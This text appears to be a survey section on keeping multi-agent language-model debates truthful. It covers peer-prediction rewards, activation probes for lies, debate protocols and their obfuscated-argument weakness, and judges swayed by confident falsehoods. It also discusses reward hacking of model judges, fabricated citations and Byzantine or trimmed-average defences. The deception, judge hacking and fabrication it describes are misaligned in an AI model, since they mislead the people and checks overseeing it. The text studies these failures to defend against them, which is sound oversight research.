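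If all the agents give the same answer and predict with certainty that everyone will, each scores ln(1/1) = 0. Empty agreement therefore gains nothing here, whereas in the two-agent example above it scored higher than honesty. However, Mytsyk and colleagues prove that on two-option questions, a group in which every agent reports the opposite of its belief gets the same information score as an honest group. They rely on ordinary models starting out close to honest.

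### How a reward reaches a model

The theorems describe agents that act to raise their scores, which a language model may not do. The easiest way to encourage this is to state the reward in the prompt, but Wynn and colleagues found that promising payoffs did not make agents keep their correct answers.

Training is more effective. Mytsyk and colleagues had SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, answer each training question 64 times under pressure from a user's opinion. They treated the 64 responses as Prelec's population of respondents and trained the model towards the highest-scoring ones, without using the correct answers. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

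Mytsyk and colleagues trained each version only once, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Its cause is also unclear. A simpler scheme that gave a bonus for rare answers also worked, while two others with honest equilibria but no such bonus did not. They therefore suspect that the bonus, rather than the equilibrium that motivated the method, reduces sycophancy. They claim to have proved only that honest answers score higher on average in a large group, not that training must make a model more honest.

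Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, trained models with a form of peer prediction for written answers. A small "expert" model estimates how likely one agent's answer is, first without help and then after reading another agent's answer. The second agent's score is the increase in log-probability. Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then trained it again to prefer high-scoring answers. This recovered most of its lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. The same training with a 7-billion-parameter judge model worked less well.

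A weak expert can be an advantage here because it depends on the agents. A misleading answer therefore damages its predictions more than those of a strong expert, which can work out most answers for itself and learns little from the agents.

A system can also apply rewards without retraining the model. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), several models judge whether another model's answers are correct. After each round, an algorithm adjusts the probabilities of their verdicts based on the rewards those verdicts earned. Chen and colleagues report accuracy gains of over 10% compared with existing methods.

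None of this applies to an agent that another company supplies for a single debate. A score can still help identify deceptive agents after the fact, and Qiu and colleagues found that their score often did this even for models that had never trained on it. But a score used this way is a detector, so someone has to measure its accuracy, and the theorems about incentives no longer support it.

### When a shared error earns the reward

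If an agent believes the answer is 1001, a rule for eliciting beliefs should reward it for saying so. Problems arise when a designer treats that reward as evidence that 1001 is correct, or when an agent that knows its peers are wrong gets a larger reward for repeating their mistake.

In the two-agent example, the second case arises when an agent knows that a popular claim is false and that its peer will call it true. The agent's penalty is 0.10 for saying "true" and 0.46 for saying "false", so the rule rewards it for endorsing the error. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that an agent knows nothing about its peer's verdict beyond what it can infer from its own. In a debate, agents read one another's answers, so the assumption fails after the first round.

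Chen and colleagues' scheme blocks the simplest form of empty agreement, in which judges call every answer correct. For each pair of judges, it counts the answers both call correct (*a*), the answers both call incorrect (*d*), and the disagreements in each direction (*b* and *c*). It then computes *ad* − *bc* for each of two batches of answers and multiplies the two results. If two judges agree that five answers in a batch of ten are correct and three are incorrect, and disagree once in each direction, the result for that batch is 5 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 14. If either judge always says "correct", the result is 0.

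However, suppose both judges call every long answer correct and every short one incorrect, and half of the ten answers are long. They get 5 × 5 − 0 = 25 for the batch. If the second batch is the same, they earn 625 in total, while the honest pair earns 196. The guarantee of honesty covers agents that decide how to report their own verdicts, but not agents that both respond to something else, such as length.

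Models that share training data and habits often respond to the same things. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether polling models could improve truthfulness on questions whose answers can't easily be checked. Polling gave no consistent gain across five benchmarks, even with 25 times the compute of a single answer. Having agents bet on the outcome doesn't remove shared errors either. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents traded on 50 questions with budgets that carried over between questions, and they still tended to be right or wrong together.

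Qiu and colleagues worried that their peer prediction method might only reward similarity to an honest majority, so they also tested it on groups of different models and on groups with equal numbers of honest and deceptive agents. It still distinguished honest agents from deceptive ones. But in another test, with four copies of Llama 3.1 8B and an expert of 7 billion parameters, deceptive agents outscored honest ones once they made up half the group. The method worked better with a smaller expert, giving mixed results only when three of the four agents were deceptive.

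The correlation between an agent's score and its accuracy also varied widely by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A designer who used these scores to pick the most truthful agent on general knowledge would therefore tend to pick a less accurate one. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models start from more similar beliefs in science and mathematics. It is also easier to reach a correct answer by reasoning in those subjects, while errors about general knowledge may come from the same texts.

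### Detecting lies from a model's activations

A detector that reads a model's activations can identify dishonesty without relying on incentives or honest peers. The usual detector is a linear probe. Researchers record the model's activations on examples of honesty and dishonesty, then find a weighted sum of those activations that separates the two. They compute the same sum for new responses and flag any whose sum exceeds a threshold.

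In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported that a small classifier could predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true, with 71 to 83% accuracy depending on the model. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then showed that such classifiers failed on simple negated statements. A classifier that had found the model's representation of truth should have handled "Paris is not in France" as well as "Paris is in France", so these classifiers had apparently learned something that only correlated with truth in their training examples.

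Later probes did much better. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested a probe on Llama 3.3 70B, using tasks that included concealing insider trading. It separated honest from deceptive responses with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this insufficient for a robust defence.

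If lies are rare, most of the answers that a lie-detecting probe flags may be honest. For example, if 100 of 10,000 answers are lies, a probe that catches 95% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers will flag 95 lies and 99 honest answers. The false alarm rate could be higher in debates than in ordinary conversation, because honest agents in a debate also discuss deception and argue for positions they may not hold.

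Probes also miss some lies. *Liars' Bench*, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published in late 2025, contains over 70,000 lies and honest responses from four open models. The detection methods they tested consistently missed some kinds of lie, especially those that could not be identified from the transcript alone. A debate most needs a detector for these lies, because a peer or judge who reads the transcript cannot catch them either.

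A probe also has to run inside the model, so if an agent comes from another company, only its operator can use the probe. The agent's peers would have to trust the operator's report of the result, or demand proof that the probe ran on the model that gave the answer. That proof would still be valid if the operator had trained the model until the probe stopped detecting its lies.

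## Checking the claim instead of the speaker

Anyone can check the answer to the cube question with a little multiplication, so nobody has to trust the agent that gave it. If every claim in a debate could be checked this easily, the group could do without reputations, certificates and lie detectors.

The argument relies on answers being easier to check than to produce, and sometimes they are far easier. A computer can check a proposed factorisation by multiplying two 300-digit primes in well under a second, but nobody has publicly factorised RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares the two kinds of task to P, the class of problems whose answers a computer can find quickly, and NP, the class whose answers it can check quickly.

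Checking has a smaller advantage over solving when language models work on ordinary problems. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested models on hard programming problems and logic puzzles. Models that solved 60 to 74% of the problems themselves judged proposed solutions correctly 76 to 91% of the time. Even this comparison overstates the advantage of checking, because a model that approved every solution would have an accuracy about equal to the share of solutions that were right.

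### Which claims have a check

| Check | Example of a claim | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Run the code | This function sorts any list of numbers | The tests may miss the list on which it fails |
| Check a formal proof | The sum of two odd numbers is always even | The formal statement may not match the claim in words |
| Compare a quotation with its source | The leaflet forbids taking this drug with alcohol | The leaflet may be wrong or out of date |
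| Repeat a measurement | This sample melts at 80 °C | Both measurements may use the same faulty thermometer |
| Cross-examine the speaker | This bridge design is safe | A consistent story may be false |
| None available | The coin landed heads, though only the speaker saw it | Nothing but the speaker's word supports the claim |

A formal proof leaves the least to judgement, because a proof-checking program accepts it only if every step follows fixed rules. Running code can also be a strong check, but only if the tests catch wrong programs. Elasky and colleagues took the programming problems for their experiments from a revised collection, whose new tests let fewer wrong programs pass than the original ones did.

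Cross-examination works differently for language models than for human witnesses, because a program can save a copy of the speaker. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe questioning such a copy as a remedy for ambiguity. Suppose an agent calls a bridge design safe, and later, when an opponent mentions lorries, replies that it only meant safe for pedestrians. If the program saved a copy of the agent when it made the original claim, the opponent can ask the copy whether "safe" includes lorries. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't choose the meaning that has since become convenient. A judge can see a contradiction between the two answers without knowing any engineering. However, the method needs the operator's cooperation, and an agent with a fully worked-out false story can tell it consistently.

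The coin is Irving and colleagues' example of a question that debate cannot settle. Many real answers mix several kinds of claims. A recommendation to change a patient's medication might include a quotation, a dosage calculation and a guess about how well the patient will stick to the treatment. A group can check the quotation and the arithmetic, but it has to decide how far to trust the agent's guess.

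### What an imperfect checker lets through

Suppose 30% of the claims in a debate are false, and a checker rejects 90% of false claims but also 10% of true ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it accepts 30 of the 300 false ones and 630 of the 700 true ones. So 30 of the 660 accepted claims are false, or about 4.5%. It also rejects 70 true claims, about a fifth of all its rejections.

The 4.5% depends on the mix of claims as well as on the checker. If 90% of the claims were false, the same checker would accept 90 false claims and 90 true ones out of every 1,000, so half of what it accepted would be wrong. An adversary can cause this by making more false claims.

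An adversary often needs to get only one false claim past the checker. If it can try ten, each with an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one will get through about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). To keep that figure below 5%, the checker would have to reject about 99.5% of false claims.

A designer could require two checkers to accept each claim. If each checker is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a false claim passes both 1% of the time, and at least one of ten false claims gets through 9.6% of the time. The pair also rejects 19% of true claims. But if the second checker is a copy of the first, it may accept nearly every false claim that the first one accepted.

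The adversary's attempts are also unlikely to be independent, because ten rewordings of one claim might all fail for the same reason. But an adversary that learns from each rejection could do better than 65%, and once it finds a kind of falsehood that the checker accepts, it can keep using that kind.

The obvious defence is to limit attempts and record which agent made them. With these error rates, the checker is nine times as likely to reject a false claim as a true one, so a few rejections are strong evidence that an agent is making false claims. MiniRep keeps such a record from its small grading model's verdicts, but an adversary that can take a new name gets a new set of attempts.

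### Debate as a way of checking

A weak checker might judge a claim better with help from an agent rewarded for refuting it. In Irving and colleagues' debate game, two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and one agent's win is the other's loss. They propose training agents on this game, in the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, an agent's best strategy is to tell the truth.

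The simplest example in "AI safety via debate" is the question of where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge only has to settle their last point of disagreement, rather than compare every destination in the world.

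To see how much this could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the human with a quick program *H* that answers yes or no. Without debaters, *H* can decide only easy questions *q*. With one agent that supplies a solution *x*, it can decide any question whose answer has a quick check. With an opponent that replies *y*, the answer is yes if

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*)

which means that Alice has some statement *x* for which *H* says yes whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" and allows harder questions. If the number of turns can grow with the question, perfect play decides every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

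One such problem is counting primes. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice says seven. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range. The true counts are four from 0 to 7 and two from 8 to 15, so to reach seven she says four and three. Bob points to the upper half. She splits it again and claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob points to the range from 12 to 15, then to 14 and 15, and then to 15. The judge checks that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

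The judge had to do some addition and test one small number. For a range of a billion numbers, the debate would need only about 30 halvings. But Bob must know at every split which count is wrong, and the theorem ensures this by assuming that both agents have unlimited computing power.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In their example, slightly tightened here, a dishonest debater says that the number RSA-2048 is prime and supports this with two claims: it has no prime factor below some number *X*, and none between *X* and its square root. Together the claims would prove that the number is prime. The honest debater can show by other means that it is not, so one of the claims must be false, but to say which one, the honest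 debater would need to know roughly where the smaller factor is. If the range were split repeatedly, the honest debater would have to factorise the number.

The judge can't simply side with whoever attacks a long argument, because an honest debater may also need a long argument, and a dishonest opponent can reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge sees a complicated case, one agent that vouches for it, and another that doubts it without naming a faulty step.

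Checking random steps of a long argument rarely finds the error when a single wrong step can invalidate the conclusion. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, checking 100 at random finds it 10% of the time. Random checks work much better on an argument that fails only if many of its steps are wrong. If at least 5% of the steps would have to be wrong for the conclusion to fail, about 60 checks are enough to find one of them with 95% probability.

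A judge could learn to recognise the trick in the RSA example, so Barnes and Christiano don't expect it to cause trouble. They were more worried by debates over physics problems, where they could build such arguments for every question they had been studying and found no reliable way to tell them from honest ones. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. If the answer is wrong, the debater soon has several plausible but false subclaims to build on, and no one knows which ones are false.

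One response is to have the debaters write out the whole argument, in steps that a person could judge, instead of exploring only a small part of it. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) designed protocols of this kind in which an honest agent with limited computing power can beat a dishonest one with exponentially more. But according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, writing out the whole argument can take far too many steps for an AI to produce, even when its own reasoning was short.

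### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debate but changes what the opponent has to do. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only gives each subclaim a probability and no longer has to find the false one. Alice must then pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither agent can find a flaw, Bob wins.

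In the RSA-2048 debate, Bob could give each of Alice's two claims a probability of 0.5. To beat him, Alice would have to say which claim deserves a higher probability. She can't, because she doesn't know where the factor is either, so the ignorance that previously protected her argument now makes it fail.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using computation comparable to the prover's. An honest prover also wins if it can break its claim into solvable subclaims in a *stable* way, which roughly means that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities do not change the conclusion.

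An argument might need 100 independent subclaims to be true. If each has a probability of 99.9%, the conclusion has a probability of about 90%. If Bob puts each at 99%, the conclusion drops to about 37%, and few judges could tell which estimate was right. The protocol rejects such an argument even if it is correct. For a large change to a program, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice supply enough tests to make the code convincing as a whole, even if Bob doubts that any single test proves much.

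This seems a reasonable tradeoff, since rejecting a fragile true argument is usually safer than accepting a false one. But the guarantee applies only to agents that have settled into their best strategies, and training may not get them there. An earlier version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, which three of the co-authors fixed by changing the definition of stability. The error doesn't count against the corrected theorem, but it shows that proofs about debate can contain mistakes, as other long arguments can.

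### Experiments with weaker judges

Experiments from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had two agents reveal pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that could see only six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. Elasky and colleagues summarise the later experiments. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer difficult reading questions. Studies in 2023 and 2024 had more success when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. The benefit shrank when the judge could read it too, which suggests that some of the benefit came from bringing evidence to the judge rather than from better checking.

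Elasky and colleagues' own judges could see everything. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the baseline, *consultancy*, only the proposer spoke. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's score (macro-F1, which gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong solutions) and how often the judge had done its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

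| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

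Debate helped when the critic was better at recognising wrong solutions than the judge was alone, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had said. Giving an agent the role of critic or verifier therefore helps little if it cannot do the job.

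With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't separate these two conditions from the general strength of the models. The gain of 14.0 points on code also fell to 7.3 when they simplified the judge's prompt. But the critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit, and rebuttals added no measurable improvement. On the code problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap, so the benefit came from an independent check and not just from another agent.

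*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate helped human judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over little-known facts about science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The judges chose between two statements before and after reading the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

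The improvement is less impressive than it looks, partly because the debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues had balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. The debate group ended nine points above the consultancy group, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance with about 100 people per experiment. A judge who is right 57.6% of the time on a two-option question is also still a poor checker.

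Debate had mixed effects on model judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Two skilled debaters may only confuse a weak judge that could have answered fairly well by itself.

Adding judges didn't fix this. Going from three model judges to seven made no significant difference under any voting or discussion rule, although a confidence-weighted vote among people reached 65.3% after debate. In discussions among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those in a wrong minority corrected theirs only 8.6% of the time. But with a mixture of models, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 11.1% of the time, and those in a wrong minority corrected theirs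 27.8% of the time.

Another option is to make the debaters cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has two consultants work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the consultants, this beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but did slightly worse than debate for stronger ones. A weak judge may find an agreed explanation easier to follow than a debate, but the consultants' agreement is reassuring only if they haven't both made the same mistake.

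### How often judges accept a confident falsehood

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) measures a judge's weakness by its *persuasion override rate*. One agent gives the correct answer to a question in neutral language, another argues forcefully for a false one, and a judge picks between them. The rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer, so a judge that guessed would score 50%.

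A second version of the rate counts confident errors more heavily. It divides the judge's total confidence in its wrong choices by its total confidence in all its choices. In one of Agarwal and Khanna's examples, the judge accepts that a penny dropped from the Empire State Building would be deadly. It rates its confidence at 4 out of 5, or 0.8, and its token probabilities give 0.92, so its combined confidence is 0.8 × 0.92, or 0.736. If that judge also answered three questions correctly with a confidence of 0.5 each, its plain override rate would be 25% and its weighted rate would be 0.736/2.236, or 33%.

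The five models tested were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Most had their lowest weighted rate when answers were limited to 90 to 120 words. Shorter answers may have left out detail a judge needs, and longer ones gave the persuader more room to argue. Most models also did worse on ordinary questions than on ones written to trick them, so a test made up of trick questions could underestimate the problem.

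The test is harsh in one way, since only the liar may be persuasive and the truthful agent cannot reply. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested persuasion in both directions on nine models, using MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. GPT-4o initially answered 55.9% of the questions correctly. After three misleading messages, it gave up 51% of its correct answers, and its accuracy fell to 27.3%. After three messages arguing for the right answer, it corrected 85% of its mistakes. True claims were therefore more persuasive than false ones. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may resist misleading messages better.

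A 51% chance of accepting a falsehood is far worse than the 10% in the earlier calculation. If the attempts were independent, an adversary making three false claims would get at least one accepted 88% of the time.

### Agents that train against their judge

Training gives a model many more than ten attempts. Each time the judge approves an answer, training makes similar answers more likely, including wrong answers the judge failed to catch. This is called reward hacking, and *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) warns that model judges of school mathematics are easy to exploit this way unless they are specially trained for the task.

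In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent helps the judge. They trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics and rewarded it for approval from a judge, a weaker Gemini model that never saw the correct answers. When the model trained alone, the judge's approval kept rising while the solutions got worse. When the model also trained as a critic of its own solutions, with a reward for getting them rejected, the judge remained about as good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

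Peak accuracy was modestly higher with the critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without it. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%. Accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the small gain because nobody can tell when to stop training without the answers.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, although a short limit also stops the critic from explaining a complicated error. They think debate training probably produces some hacking of this kind by default. This casts doubt on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the judge has a bias that either side can learn.

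### Evidence as a separate point of failure

A judge can follow an argument perfectly and still be wrong if the evidence is false. An agent might cite a paper that does not exist, misquote a real one, or quote it accurately in support of a claim it doesn't show. A judge who reads only the transcript can't detect the fake paper or the misquote, and may miss the misused quote without the surrounding text.

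Irving and colleagues recognized this problem from the start. They let agents show the judge small parts of a source that is too large for the judge to read, but say that debate works only if "this revealed context cannot be a lie". In their experiment with handwritten digits, an agent could choose which pixels to show but could not change them, whereas an agent that types a quotation into a debate can alter it.

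Rewarding persuasion seems to make fabrication more common. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models solely to shift another model's beliefs, and fabrications per game more than quadrupled. Combining guidance on acceptable strategies with penalties for bad ones gave the best compromise between persuasiveness and good conduct, but a system can penalise only the fabrications it detects.

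A verifier therefore has to fetch the source itself, because an agent that invents a quotation can also invent a page that contains it. Relying on memory isn't much better than trusting that page, especially if the verifier runs on the same model as the agent and tends to make the same mistakes. Once it has the document, the verifier must still judge whether the passage supports the claim, so its own error rate matters again.

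*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that access to evidence made a larger difference than the number of agents. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, letting agents retrieve text cut the share of failed debates from 74.6% to 36.4%. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect. The agents were mostly small or medium-sized open models, which have more to gain from retrieval than a model that already knows the answer. Retrieval can also help an adversary by supplying material that strengthens a misleading argument.

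Agents also have to use what they retrieve. Pitre and colleagues found that after a group had agreed too early, its agents were 2.8 times as likely as usual to ignore a tool's result. Checking the evidence before the agents see one another's answers would be safer, because they would not yet have a consensus to defend.

Checking every citation may take too much work, and a small sample can easily miss the bad ones. If an answer cites 20 sources and two are invented, checking five at random finds at least one invented source only 45% of the time. An opponent that has read the sources can do better by naming a suspicious citation, so the verifier has to look up only that one. The opponent doesn't need a good reputation, because the verifier can check whether the document exists.

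## Limiting the influence of any one agent

A verifier can check whether a document exists, but not how well a patient will stick to a treatment. For claims it can't check, a group can still limit the harm from one unreliable agent, even if nobody knows which agent that is. *Influence control* means bounding how far any one agent can move the group's result.

Averaging the agents' reports limits how much any one agent can change the result. If ten agents each report a probability, one agent can move the average by at most 0.1, by changing its own report from 0 to 1. But it can also persuade the other nine to change their reports, so a designer has to limit both its weight in the average and its influence on the discussion beforehand.

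### Byzantine agreement

In 1980, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport asked how computers can agree on a value when some of them are faulty. A faulty computer in their problem may do anything, including sending conflicting messages to different peers. They later retold the problem as a story about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some are traitors, which is why computer scientists call such faults Byzantine.

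If agents cannot sign their messages, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to guarantee agreement when *f* of them are faulty, so three agents are too few to withstand one liar. Suppose A sends its answer to B and C, who then compare what they received. C received 31, but B says that A sent 18. Either B is lying or A sent two different answers, and C can't tell which. Because A may be honest, C has to settle on the 31 it received directly. But if A is the liar, B follows the same reasoning and settles on 18, so the two honest agents disagree.

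Adding a fourth agent, D, solves the problem. B, C and D now each have three reports of what A sent. If A is honest and B lies, C and D still have two true reports against one false one. If A lies, the other three pass on its messages truthfully, so they all have the same three reports and reach the same conclusion. Signatures would also help, because B could not forge A's signature on the answer 18.

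In the basic debate procedure, one program pastes the same answers into every prompt, so no agent can send different answers to different peers, and the program can count the votes. Byzantine agreement becomes useful when agents from different companies exchange messages directly, without a program they all trust.

The protocol guarantees that the honest agents all settle on the same value, and that they keep their starting value if they all share one. It does not guarantee that the value is correct. If every honest agent starts with 1001 on the cube question, a protocol that works perfectly will make them all finish with 1001.

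"Honest" here means only that an agent follows the protocol, so a sincere mistake isn't a fault. A designer could count mistakes as faults, but the bound would then give little assurance. Ten agents can withstand three faults, but if each is independently right 70% of the time, more than three will be wrong on 35% of questions. Agents that share their errors could all be wrong at once.

### Trimmed averages

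When agents report numbers, a few extreme reports can shift the average a long way. Suppose seven agents estimate the probability that a drug is safe for a patient, and report 0.02, 0.05, 0.70, 0.72, 0.74, 0.75 and 0.78. The average is 0.54, which is not close to anyone's estimate. A trimmed average leaves out the lowest and highest reports, dropping the same number of each. With two dropped from each end, only 0.70, 0.72 and 0.74 remain, and their average is 0.72.

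If at most two agents are lying, the trimmed average falls within the range of the honest reports. A false report remains after the lowest reports are trimmed only if two other reports are at least as low. At most one of those comes from the other liar, so at least one is honest. The same argument applies at the high end. If the agents with the two lowest reports are the liars, they can move the trimmed average only between 0.72 and 0.76, whereas they could move an ordinary average anywhere from 0.53 to 0.81.

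This protection weakens when honest agents disagree. If their reports run from 0.2 to 0.9, a liar can mislead the group considerably while staying inside that range. Trimming also works only for answers where a middle value makes sense. On the cube question, 18 lies between 13 and 31, but it isn't a compromise between them.

Now suppose the two low reports came from the only agents that knew about a dangerous interaction with the patient's other medication. Trimming discards the reports that the group needed. The trimmed average would be 0.72 whether those agents reported 0.02 and 0.05 or both reported 0.69, so their knowledge has no effect on it. If the drug turns out to be unsafe, the Brier penalty is 0.52 for the trimmed average, 0.29 for the ordinary average, and about 0.001 for the average of those two agents' reports.

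Reliability weights could preserve the experts' influence if the experts' track records covered drug interactions. Otherwise, trimming would be better used to decide what to check. The program would send an unusually low report to a verifier before deciding whether to drop it, and here the verifier could look up the interaction.

### Tests of agreement among language models

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language models could reach agreement just by talking. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group had 50 rounds to settle on one of the starting numbers. In every round, each agent proposed a number, gave a reason and voted on whether to stop. No number was better than any other, so the game tested agreement rather than accuracy.

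Even without an adversary, the groups succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. Qwen3-14B succeeded 67.4% of the time and the smaller Qwen3-8B 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of sixteen 33.3%. An ordinary program could win this version of the game in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number. Telling Qwen3-14B in the prompt that saboteurs might be present, although none were, lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

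When Berdoz and colleagues added between one and four adversaries to eight honest agents, agreement became rarer still. The groups mostly ran out of time and seldom stopped on an invalid result. An adversary may therefore be able to block a decision that it can't control, so a debate needs a deadline and a rule for choosing an answer when the deadline arrives.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested trimming in a similar game. It ran 15 honest copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, alongside adversaries that tried to split the group by pushing its numbers up or down. Before each agent saw the latest proposals, the program removed the highest and lowest ones, as many from each end as there were adversaries. With four adversaries, the honest agents all agreed in three of ten runs without trimming and in all ten with it. With six adversaries and no trimming,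 the group failed in every run, whether it had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

The 3*f* + 1 bound allows up to seven adversaries alongside 15 honest agents, so the unfiltered groups failed where agreement was possible in theory. The theorem guarantees only that some procedure will reach agreement, and a language model prompted to cooperate isn't necessarily following that procedure.

The filter also worked when the program trimmed for six adversaries but fewer were present. With no adversaries, it raised agreement from six in ten runs to every run, so part of its benefit may come from giving agents fewer numbers to choose from. It also worked with more adversaries than the bound allows, but Anand and Pappas point out that their adversaries pushed towards the extremes, which trimming removes. An adversary that stayed within the range of the honest agents' numbers could evade the filter.

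### Private answers and hidden votes

The simplest way to limit any one agent's influence during a conversation is to have all the agents answer before it starts. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had to do this in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* to get any disagreements to study, because a model that saw another model's answer first generally adopted it, even if it would have answered differently alone.

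*MediHive*, a system for medical questions by Wang and Yang (2026), also collects independent first answers. If fewer than 80% of the agents agree, they challenge and defend one another's reasoning for a fixed number of turns, and revise their recorded answers only afterwards. One dissenter can therefore trigger a debate in a group of four, where the other three make up 75%, but not in a group of five. If the agents agree from the start, they skip the debate, which saves time but leaves a shared mistake unchallenged.

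Agents in *MediHive* first answer privately, then read one another's work before they revise. Answering privately therefore delays their influence on one another but does not prevent it. The first answers are still useful as a record for checking how agents later changed their answers.

A designer could also hide the agents' names, so that a label such as "expert" can't lend weight to a bad argument. But then the other agents couldn't use a peer's record to judge its arguments. Anonymity also may not protect them. In Wiesmeier and colleagues' water-pipe experiment, the leader was easier to mislead when its advisers were anonymous than when they were identified by number.

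Hiding the vote count seems more promising. If seven agents answer 18 and two answer 31, the program could show the tenth agent each answer once, with one argument for it. The agent would then have less reason to conform, and clones would gain no extra influence over it by repeating one another. The group would lose little information, because the program can still count the votes at the end. But the program would have to remove claims such as "everyone else agrees" from the arguments, or an adversary could invent a majority.

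### Fewer links between agents

If each agent reads only some of its peers, an adversary reaches fewer agents directly, but it makes up a larger share of what those agents read. In a ring of ten agents, where each reads only its two neighbours, an adversary supplies half of what each neighbour reads from its peers, compared with a ninth if every agent reads all the others equally.

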